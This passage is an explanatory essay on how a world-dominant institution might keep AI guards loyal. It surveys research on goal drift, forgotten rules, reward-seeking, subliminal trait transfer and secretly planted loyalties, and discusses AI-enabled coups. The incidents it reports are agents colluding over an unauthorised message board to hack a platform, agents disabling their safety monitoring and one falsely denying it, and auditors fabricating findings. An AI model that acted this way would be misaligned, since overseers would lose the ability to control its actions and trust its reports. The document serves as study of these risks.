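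World output is now roughly 120 trillion dollars, so the current bill would be five to nine times that. If the price of A100s fell a hundredfold from its 2026 level, the bill would be about 9 percent of world output.

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports a 40 percent rise in H100 rental prices as demand for AI soared in 2026. The rise probably reflects a shortage of chips more than the long-run cost of watching people. Nobody could rent 64 billion chips at today's price, because that many don't exist. Better software can also do the same work with fewer calculations, so the cost of a watcher can fall even while the price of a chip rises.

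The calculation also covers only human subjects. If a singleton's population included many AI systems whose loyalty was uncertain, it would have to watch them too. If each AI worker had a watcher of similar size, watching would take half of the computing power the two used, however cheap computing became. The resources needed for watching would then be a constant share of output, so they would grow with the economy. A watcher might also fail to understand what a much more capable AI was doing. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that a singleton might therefore have to ban any AI more capable than its own.

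### What would still need watching

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mean one watcher per person as an upper limit. They think a dominant institution would probably need to prevent only extremely destructive weapons and unauthorised journeys to parts of space it didn't yet govern. They admit that the minimum is harder to estimate than the maximum.

On this account, most people could say and do what they liked. An institution whose essential supporters were all reliable AI systems would have little reason to censor anyone, because public opinion couldn't threaten it. It could even let people change its policies by voting while preventing them from overthrowing it. But it might still have to suppress an idea that could corrupt its AI systems, or a technology that would let someone build better ones.

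The ban on leaving could give a singleton a reason to accumulate resources. Anyone who got away could build a separate civilisation and eventually return as a rival. That danger would probably end once the singleton had sent out its own settlers and controlled every resource within reach. So even a singleton that wanted nothing more from space might occupy it to avoid policing departures forever. It could stop expanding when nothing was left to occupy, and it wouldn't have to expand at all if policing departures took little effort.

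Distant colonies would be hard to audit, but *AGI and Lock-in* argues that enough error correction could keep them loyal, and that rules written in advance could settle any differences when they met again. A cautious institution could instead occupy only a few neighbouring star systems, where messages would arrive within a few years. It could then survive the end of the Earth, but it would leave the rest of space open to anyone who escaped.

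Finnveden and his co-authors identify cybersecurity as the main uncertainty in their account of what needs control. In a centralised world, a single hack might cause worldwide damage that it couldn't cause in a divided one. This is the kind of common cause that, on one of the earlier cost curves, made a million years of safety impossible at any level of spending. The singleton could keep some systems offline or run them on different software, but its central AI would then find them harder to check.

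Even if every step of the argument works, the institution has to keep replacing damaged copies, resetting and testing its agents, and watching for dangerous weapons for as long as it lasts. The argument supports the claim that this upkeep would stay level and take few resources. If a singleton stopped growing and inventing, the work might hardly change from one century to the next.

### Guards copied from one person

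One of the three, Carl Shulman, had described a similar police force more than a decade earlier. His *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) considers emulations, which are computer models of particular human brains that behave as those people would. An institution could take a saved emulation, test its loyalties in staged situations and copy it billions of times to staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force. The copies could be as numerous as all other residents combined. Each would work only briefly before a fresh copy of the same saved state replaced it, so that its views had no time to change.

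The copies would have to accept their own deletion. Shulman uses the term "superorganism" for a group whose members would accept it for a shared aim. He expects competition to favour such groups because they could outproduce workers who wanted to survive. Some people might accept deletion if an identical copy carried on. In a survey that Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that someone survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought the person dies. A guard who came to believe that being replaced by a copy meant dying would have a strong reason to rebel before the next replacement.

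*AGI and Lock-in* notes that copied people have another weakness. Many human goals refer to oneself, so two copies of a selfish person each want their own comfort and can come into conflict over it. This is one reason the paper favors AI built from scratch. It also notes that frequent resets and some of the tests would raise severe ethical problems if applied to human minds, and perhaps to AI minds too. A ruler who cared about these problems would have fewer ways to keep guards loyal.

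Hanson adds that evolution and culture have long shaped people to work in loyal teams, so making minds still more loyal might weaken some other trait, such as mental agility. He also argues that property rights, contracts and trade could achieve most of the cooperation that Shulman expects from shared values. That may be true of production, but contracts need someone to enforce them, which is the job of the police force under discussion.

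In the coalition models, factions purge one another because nobody can enforce their promises. Shulman's scheme could help with this. Each faction could contribute copies of people it trusted to a joint inspection team. The team would run inside a program that everyone could examine, and could send only short public messages, which would make secret codes difficult. After each inspection, the copies would return to their saved state and forget any secrets they had seen. Any member could raise the alarm alone. Shulman designed this for distrustful states, but the ministries or provinces of a world government could use it too, provided they trusted the computers that ran the program.

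### Subjects who would never want to rebel

William MacAskill's essay for Forethought goes further than *AGI and Lock-in*. If rulers could design their subjects to be loyal, they could stop guarding against rebellion. Most new beings would be AI systems whose makers chose their preferences, and parents might eventually be able to choose the preferences of their biological children. MacAskill therefore thinks the people of a future dictatorship would probably support it sincerely.

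MacAskill illustrates the idea by imagining that Stalin had filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. But Stalin wanted to be in charge, and each copy would presumably want the same, so loyal subjects would have to share the ruler's aims but not his ambition. In the coalition model with equally strong factions, a Politburo of ten Stalins would be unstable, because seven of them could safely purge the other three.

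People might also make their own loyalties permanent. MacAskill suggests that someone could choose to prefer obeying a religious teacher, and to prefer never losing that preference. If such changes were possible and others could verify them, a ruling council could require every new member to become permanently loyal to it. That would remove the threat of a faction defecting, at least among members whose commitment covered every situation that later arose.

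A ruler would have to be certain of everyone's loyalty to stop watching altogether, and no test would quite provide that certainty. The ruler would need about 24 billion trials without a rebellion to be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 subject in 8 billion would rebel in a given situation. Computers might run that many trials on copies of an AI, but nobody could do so with human children. Even the results of the AI trials would apply only to situations like those tested.

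But a singleton might not need certainty. A lone rebel among billions of loyal neighbours could do very little without a weapon of mass destruction, and the neighbours would report the plot. The singleton could then watch only dangerous materials and machines instead of people. It would also need to protect the process that designed its subjects, because an error there could produce a whole generation of rebels.

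AI designed to be loyal poses a different danger to a world republic. The Forethought note on world government suggests fixing each country's voting power, because a country might otherwise outvote all the others by quickly creating digital citizens. Fixed shares would prevent this between countries, but a governor within one could still create a million loyal voters before an election. To remain a republic, the world state would have to decide who could create voters and keep enforcing that decision.

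### Moving the danger to whoever shapes the AI

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar start, like *AGI and Lock-in*, from the observation that even dictators now depend on soldiers, officials and workers, some of whom may refuse terrible orders. AI could replace all of them, including the ruler's closest allies. A ruler who had completed this replacement might stay in power indefinitely, but the transition would also give others new ways to seize power.

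The report describes three of them. AI systems could be openly loyal to one leader, who would then be free to ignore the law. They could be secretly loyal to someone other than their apparent master. Or a few people could have sole access to the most capable AI and use it to plan a takeover, design weapons or hack the army's machines.

Secret loyalty is the most serious of these for an established ruler, because the guards seem reliable until they betray him. Davidson and his co-authors think the leaders of AI projects are the most likely to plant one. Once AI does most AI research, a chief executive could order it to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, which could pass it on to its successors. The army might test its robots carefully and still miss a loyalty planted years earlier in systems it never bought.

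A plotter might need only a few of the guards. In *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan, 2025), a podcast interview, Davidson draws on the political scientist Naunihal Singh's account of military coups. Soldiers want to be on the winning side and to avoid killing one another, so plotters try to convince everyone that they have already won. They seize a radio station and announce that the generals support them. If nobody objects, the claim becomes believable. Even if most soldiers prefer the old government, none can be sure that the others do.

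Davidson infers that a secretly loyal tenth of an AI army could be enough for a coup if the rest would do nothing in a constitutional crisis. A rule that armed robots do nothing when the law is unclear would help whoever moved first, even though it sounds safe. The alternative is to build robots that judge for themselves which orders are lawful and refuse the others. Forethought favours this for democracies, but warns that people may be reluctant to trust machines with such judgments. The ability to refuse a usurper would also let robots refuse the rightful ruler, so their designers would still face the guardianship dilemma.

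Resetting the guards would not remove a secret loyalty that was there from the start. In *AGI and Lock-in*, the original AI is the standard for judging all later ones, so each reset would restore the secret loyalty. If there were a 10 percent chance that someone had secretly corrupted the original, comparing later AIs with it would never reduce that risk.

Each new generation of AI guards adds risk. Suppose each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of acquiring a hidden loyalty that its successors inherit. The chance that the guards are compromised is almost 10 percent after 100 generations and 63 percent after 1,000. A singleton could avoid this risk by keeping its original AIs and building no new ones. Its safety would then depend on the originals being sound and on no challenger building anything better.

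Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent providers and never let one person direct enough of it to stage a coup. A singleton that grew out of a single AI project would have no independent providers, but it could set up several and keep them apart, so that one corrupt developer couldn't control every guard and a flaw in one kind of AI wouldn't affect the rest. However, the providers could become factions with armies. *AGI and Lock-in* generally prefers one central source to interpret the institution's goals, because AI systems with separate interpretations might come to disagree and fight.

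Audits could catch some hidden loyalties, but auditors may have weaker AI than the people they are checking, or too little access to the audited AI's workings and training data. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026) reports that researchers can already train experimental models with hidden loyalties that escape detection by auditors who see only the models' outputs.

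## Tests and incidents that show how well AI agents stay loyal

AI guards could also be unreliable even if nobody had planted a hidden loyalty in them. They might drift from their instructions during a long job, pick up unwanted traits from one another in training, or act together against orders. Researchers have looked for all three problems in today's AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks. In 2026, some of these failures also happened outside planned experiments. These agents are the closest existing examples of the staff a singleton might rely on, though none of them guarded a government.

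### Losing the goal during long work

To measure drift, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They instructed each model either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each quarter, the model received news stories and emails that contained arguments for the other goal but no orders to change. The drift score is the share of the budget that this pressure diverted. A model that put 80 percent of its money into stocks that suited its goal without pressure, and 60 percent under pressure, scored 0.2.

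When the instructions stated the goal only briefly, models told to maximise profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and models told to cut emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Telling models to pursue one goal and ignore the other greatly reduced drift.

A harder test resembled a temporary grant of emergency powers. The model had to pursue profits for a set period as a means of cutting emissions, then go back to cutting them directly. The longer this period lasted, the worse the models were at switching back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, some with a 64-quarter profit period. All four models were worse at selling their old holdings than at choosing new ones. A singleton's agents might similarly stop making emergency arrests but fail to release the people already in prison.

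Agents seem to drift partly because they imitate their own past behaviour. When Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary period with meaningless filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared. When they instead filled the record with nonsense replies, the models became more likely to fail. They consider this evidence only suggestive, but it supports resetting agents often, since a fresh copy has no past behaviour to imitate.

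Ten months later, *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed almost no drift over 30 quarters of the original pressure test. But many of them strayed from their goal when they took over a fund from GPT-4o mini, which had already drifted, and could read its record. Some recognised the correct goal but still didn't pursue it fully. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. In a second setting, a hospital emergency room where the agents had to put insured patients first, most models recovered after such a handover.

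A singleton that replaced a drifting official with a fresh copy would therefore have to decide how much of the old official's record to pass on. The copy would need some of the record to know the job, but it might continue the drift if it received all of it.

Loyal agents also have to accept a lawful change of orders. In another of these tests, models pursued profits for 15 quarters before the researchers rewrote their instructions, unannounced, to favour low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profits. Agents that behave like those two might keep serving a world republic's old government after it lost an election, though a clear announcement would probably help.

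AI agents can drift from their instructions more readily towards some values than others. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding agents on 12 tasks in a row, with a rule that favoured one value over another, such as speed over security. The code contained comments with arguments against the rule. By the ninth task, GPT-5 mini was breaking the speed-first rule in all ten runs, but it hardly ever broke the opposite rule. Claude Haiku 4.5 also yielded to some appeals to privacy and security. Grok Code Fast 1 drifted the other way and abandoned a rule that protected privacy.

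A dictator would see a danger in guards who disobey when someone appeals to their conscience. Such guards might protect a republic, but the agents in this experiment couldn't tell whether the warnings they read were genuine. A plotter might therefore turn such guards against a lawful government by leaving convincing false warnings.

### Forgotten rules and cheap reminders

An agent can also break a rule because it can no longer see the rule. During long jobs, agents save space by replacing the older part of their record with a summary. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models rules such as never emailing anyone outside the company, let a summary replace the early record, then asked for something the rule prohibited. No model broke a rule while it could see the full record. After the summary, the models broke the rule 30 percent of the time. In a sample of 81 of these cases with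 a summary, they broke the rule 40 percent of the time when the summary left it out, and never when the summary kept it.

Violations rose by 50 percentage points for company rules, but by only 6 points for actions that the models often refuse anyway, such as deleting a live database. Most of a singleton's laws might resemble the company rules, because general training would not have taught them.

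Repeating the rule after every summary, a very small-scale example of level upkeep, brought violations back to zero. The reminder took about 47 tokens (the word fragments that language models read), less than half a percent of the text in a realistic job.

The writer of the summary mattered more than the agent that read it. In a smaller test, GLM-5.1 broke the rules 7 percent of the time with summaries it had written itself, and 53 percent of the time with summaries by a DeepSeek model. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes consulting fresh copies of an AI on important decisions. Sound copies could therefore still decide wrongly if whoever briefed them left something out.

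AI agents can also break down during very long jobs. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, describes tests in which models ran a simulated vending-machine business, with runs of more than 20 million tokens. Capable models usually made a profit, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop of confused behaviour and rarely recovered. These breakdowns were not clearly linked to how full the model's memory was, so more memory might not prevent them.

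A supervisor could watch for such trouble. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a method that leaves the working agents unchanged and trains a separate agent to notice when they stray and steer them back. In a singleton, this supervisor would guard the working agents permanently.

### Learning to please the examiner

Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning. An automated grader scores the agent's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The agent may learn to do the job as intended or to do whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards the right behaviour, nobody can tell from watching the agent which it has learned.

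Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether models follow users or the grader by changing what the models believed about each. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. In the second copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. The direction in which coding style changes between the two copies shows whether the model follows users or the grader.

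They applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. When the documents described a conflict that didn't involve the grader, the models' preferences changed much less over the run.

The same method also worked for honesty. A model promised a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then found it needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke its promise.

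| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40 percent | 24 percent |
| Late in training | 87 percent | 9 percent |

The late version looked more honest than the early one when it believed honesty would score well. A world power without rivals that tested its guards only under those conditions would have concluded that training had improved them.

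The trend was clear on some coding tests and mixed on others. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. Whether a model tries to please the grader may therefore depend on how, or how much, its developer trains it.

An agent that mainly aims to pass tests would behave well in any simulated crisis it thought someone was grading, even if it had no plot to hide. Højmark and colleagues saw a version of this in their experiment, where some models recognised the test and chose the users' preference because they expected graders to reward it.

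### Why training spreads traits nobody asked for

A trait can become more common in training just because it tends to appear alongside good work. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In the simplest case, a model chooses among a fixed set of answers, and each answer either has the trait or lacks it. Let s be 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let w be the factor by which training multiplies that answer's probability. Then

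change in the average of s = Cov(w, s),

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together.

Suppose that half of a model's answers are good, and that flattery appears in 60 percent of the good answers and 40 percent of the bad ones, so half of all answers contain flattery. Training then raises the share of good answers from 50 to 80 percent. The factor by which each group's share changes, w, is 1.6 for good answers and 0.4 for bad ones, and the covariance between w and flattery is 0.06. Flattery therefore rises from 50 to 56 percent of answers, although the grader never rewarded it. In experiments with a simple artificial model, traits positively correlated with reward became more common and traits negatively correlated with it became less common, as expected.

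Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a broader mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of training, more variety favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. For example, if a developer trains a model for 1,000 rounds on one task, a habit that suits only that task can get 1,000 rounds of reinforcement. If the developer spreads those rounds evenly over 100 tasks, each such habit gets only 10, but the habit of working out what the grader wants can still benefit from all 1,000. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion using a toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking win even if it is very rare at the start.

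If this is right, a singleton would face a trade-off between versatile guards and guards that care about more than their scores. It might be safer with many kinds of guard, each trained for one job, but it would then have many more designs to check.

### Traits that pass unseen between models

A singleton might also use its current AI to produce training material for the next generation. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025) that shows a hidden risk of doing this. They told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats or some other animal, and had it continue sequences of numbers. Then they trained a "student" model on those numbers alone, and it sometimes acquired the same obsession. They called this subliminal learning and found it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

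They also found that a misaligned teacher could pass on its bad behaviour in this way, generally only when the teacher and student started from the same underlying model. A singleton that staffed its government with copies of one trusted AI would meet that condition everywhere. Inspectors could read all the training material and find nothing wrong with it.

Researchers dispute how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a method that saves compute by adjusting a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. If that is the full explanation, a singleton could avoid the problem by paying for a different method. But OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works, so outsiders can't easily check whether LoRA explains the GPT results.

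A trait can also change as it passes from teacher to student. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) used teacher models that favoured particular shades of red. Students of the teacher that preferred vermilion increased their preference for red and for scarlet more than their preference for vermilion. An inspector who tested a new generation of models only for the known faults of the old one could miss a closely related fault.

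AI inspectors can also have incentives to report falsely. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained models to investigate other models for hidden behaviour. When they rewarded an auditor for finding something worrying, it learned to fabricate alarming findings or announce conclusions it hadn't established. Stasi officers responded similarly to rewards for recruiting informants.

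In a better method, a judge compared two investigations of the same model, and the targets included innocent models. Under this method a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, came to match the larger Claude Opus 4.6 as an auditor and very rarely accused an innocent model. So a singleton might be able to build cheap auditors, provided it rewarded them for accuracy and not for the number of accusations they made. Rosu and Wang also cite a finding that existing auditing systems largely fail against models hardened to resist them, which are the models a ruler would most need to catch.

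### Agents in teams

Like the guards in Sagan's calculations, AI agents may shirk when they work in groups. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) gave software and consulting tasks to single agents and to teams in which every agent had received alignment training. The teams behaved less safely, and much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, a term from studies of why bystanders fail to help in an emergency when others are present. Agents in teams checked less, and more often ignored problems or passed them on.

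Suppose a lone agent checks a risky step 90 percent of the time, but each member of a team of four checks it only 40 percent of the time. If the four decide independently, the chance that at least one of them checks is 87 percent, so the team is slightly less safe than the lone agent despite having four times the staff.

Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help, but naming one agent as safety lead did, and so did having a coordinator publish a safety specification. Both measures take few resources, but a safety lead concentrates responsibility, so a plotter might need to corrupt only that one agent. A singleton could appoint two leads, much as Russian nuclear guards work in threes, but each lead might again leave the checking to the other.

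### Agents that coordinated without permission

AI agents can band together without a human plotter. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, the independent evaluator METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to do so mainly to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

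This motive fits the worry about models that try to please their grader. It also weakens the argument that AI guards would escape the guardianship dilemma because they have no wish to rule. These agents showed no sign of wanting power for its own sake, but they broke important limits to serve a narrow aim. An AI guard that cared only about its performance review could be dangerous if it discovered that it could interfere with the reviewers.

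More than half of the agents on the message board joined in, far more than the 10% that Tom Davidson thinks might be enough for a coup if the rest did nothing. However, the test was of hacking, so breaking into systems was part of the work, and agents with other duties might have been less willing. Agents with similar training and the same task are likely to make the same choice, so one flaw could produce hundreds of accomplices at once, without the slow recruitment that gives human plots away.

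In October 2026, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. The company thought this might be "benign" persistence in finishing a task but admitted it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

This uncertainty would be a problem for a ruler whose guards had disabled the monitoring. Clearer orders might be enough if the guards had been overzealous. If they had been trying to escape control, clearer orders would achieve little, and the ruler might have to replace every guard with the same training. Like the rulers in the models of dictatorship, OpenAI couldn't tell what its subordinates wanted, although it could examine their records.

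### Repairing known failures

AI can also help fix failures in other AI models. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* that AI agents working as safety researchers had devised training methods and data to reduce ten failures in small open models. These failures included deception, flattery of users and compliance with harmful requests. The agents' best methods significantly reduced all ten while largely preserving the models' abilities. The methods also worked on a test the agents had not trained for, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

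The best AI methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who each had up to eight hours and a single attempt to develop one. Giving the AI researchers human ideas to start from did not improve their results. If AI research lowers the cost of repairing failures in this way, a singleton's guards could keep up with new faults without taking a growing share of output.

Earlier repair methods often failed because trainers punished only the misbehaviour they could see. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Cloud (2026) found that when training penalised whatever an imperfect monitor flagged, models learned to misbehave in ways it missed. Cloud's alternative lets the flagged examples change only a separate set of parameters, which the trainers then delete. This reduced or ended the misbehaviour, and the models stayed better at their tasks. Because the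 monitor played no part in the reward, the models had no incentive to fool it. The main experiments used models with up to 8 billion parameters, and a related test on one with 32 billion had a similar result.

All these successes concern failures that researchers could already measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that work that is hard to check poses the larger risk. Even if they were all honest, AIs doing alignment research could produce a convincing case that the next generation is safe, with a serious mistake in it that neither they nor their human colleagues notice. The developers would then release a misaligned system, fully confident that it was safe.

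### What more time and no competitors would change

A world power without rivals could avoid some of these failures by spending more. Developers shorten agents' records to save money, and shorter summaries lose more rules. When Chen cut the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88 to 23 percent, and violations rose from 7 to 28 percent. A world power could afford long records, and it could give its agents thorough safety training, which the tested versions of o3 had not received. But Højmark and colleagues warn that such training may only teach a model what graders want in the situations it covers, without changing its underlying aims, in which case more years of the same training wouldn't help.

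High failure rates in today's agents are weak evidence of what is possible, since models improved so much on the investment test in ten months. Even low failure rates fall well short of proving that guards are safe enough. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no wrong purchases in 240 runs, but with 95 percent confidence this rules out only failure rates above about 1 in 80. At that rate, if a million guards each faced one such test a year, 12,500 would fail. A singleton could run far more trials, but disloyal agents that recognised the trials could pass them all.

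Outsiders did some of the most useful checking in these cases. METR investigated another organisation's agents, and vigji could question the result about pleasing graders because Olmo's developers had published their model at several stages. A world power would have no foreign laboratories to find its mistakes. It could let independent critics inside its territory examine its guards, but the critics would need the kind of access a plotter would want.

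New models also keep making old tests obsolete. A singleton that kept improving its AI would have to keep inventing new tests, and this work would grow if each generation were harder to examine than the last. If it kept the same agents for centuries, it would mostly have to remind them of their rules, restart the ones that strayed and audit a sample of the others. The amount of work would then depend mainly on how many agents it ran.
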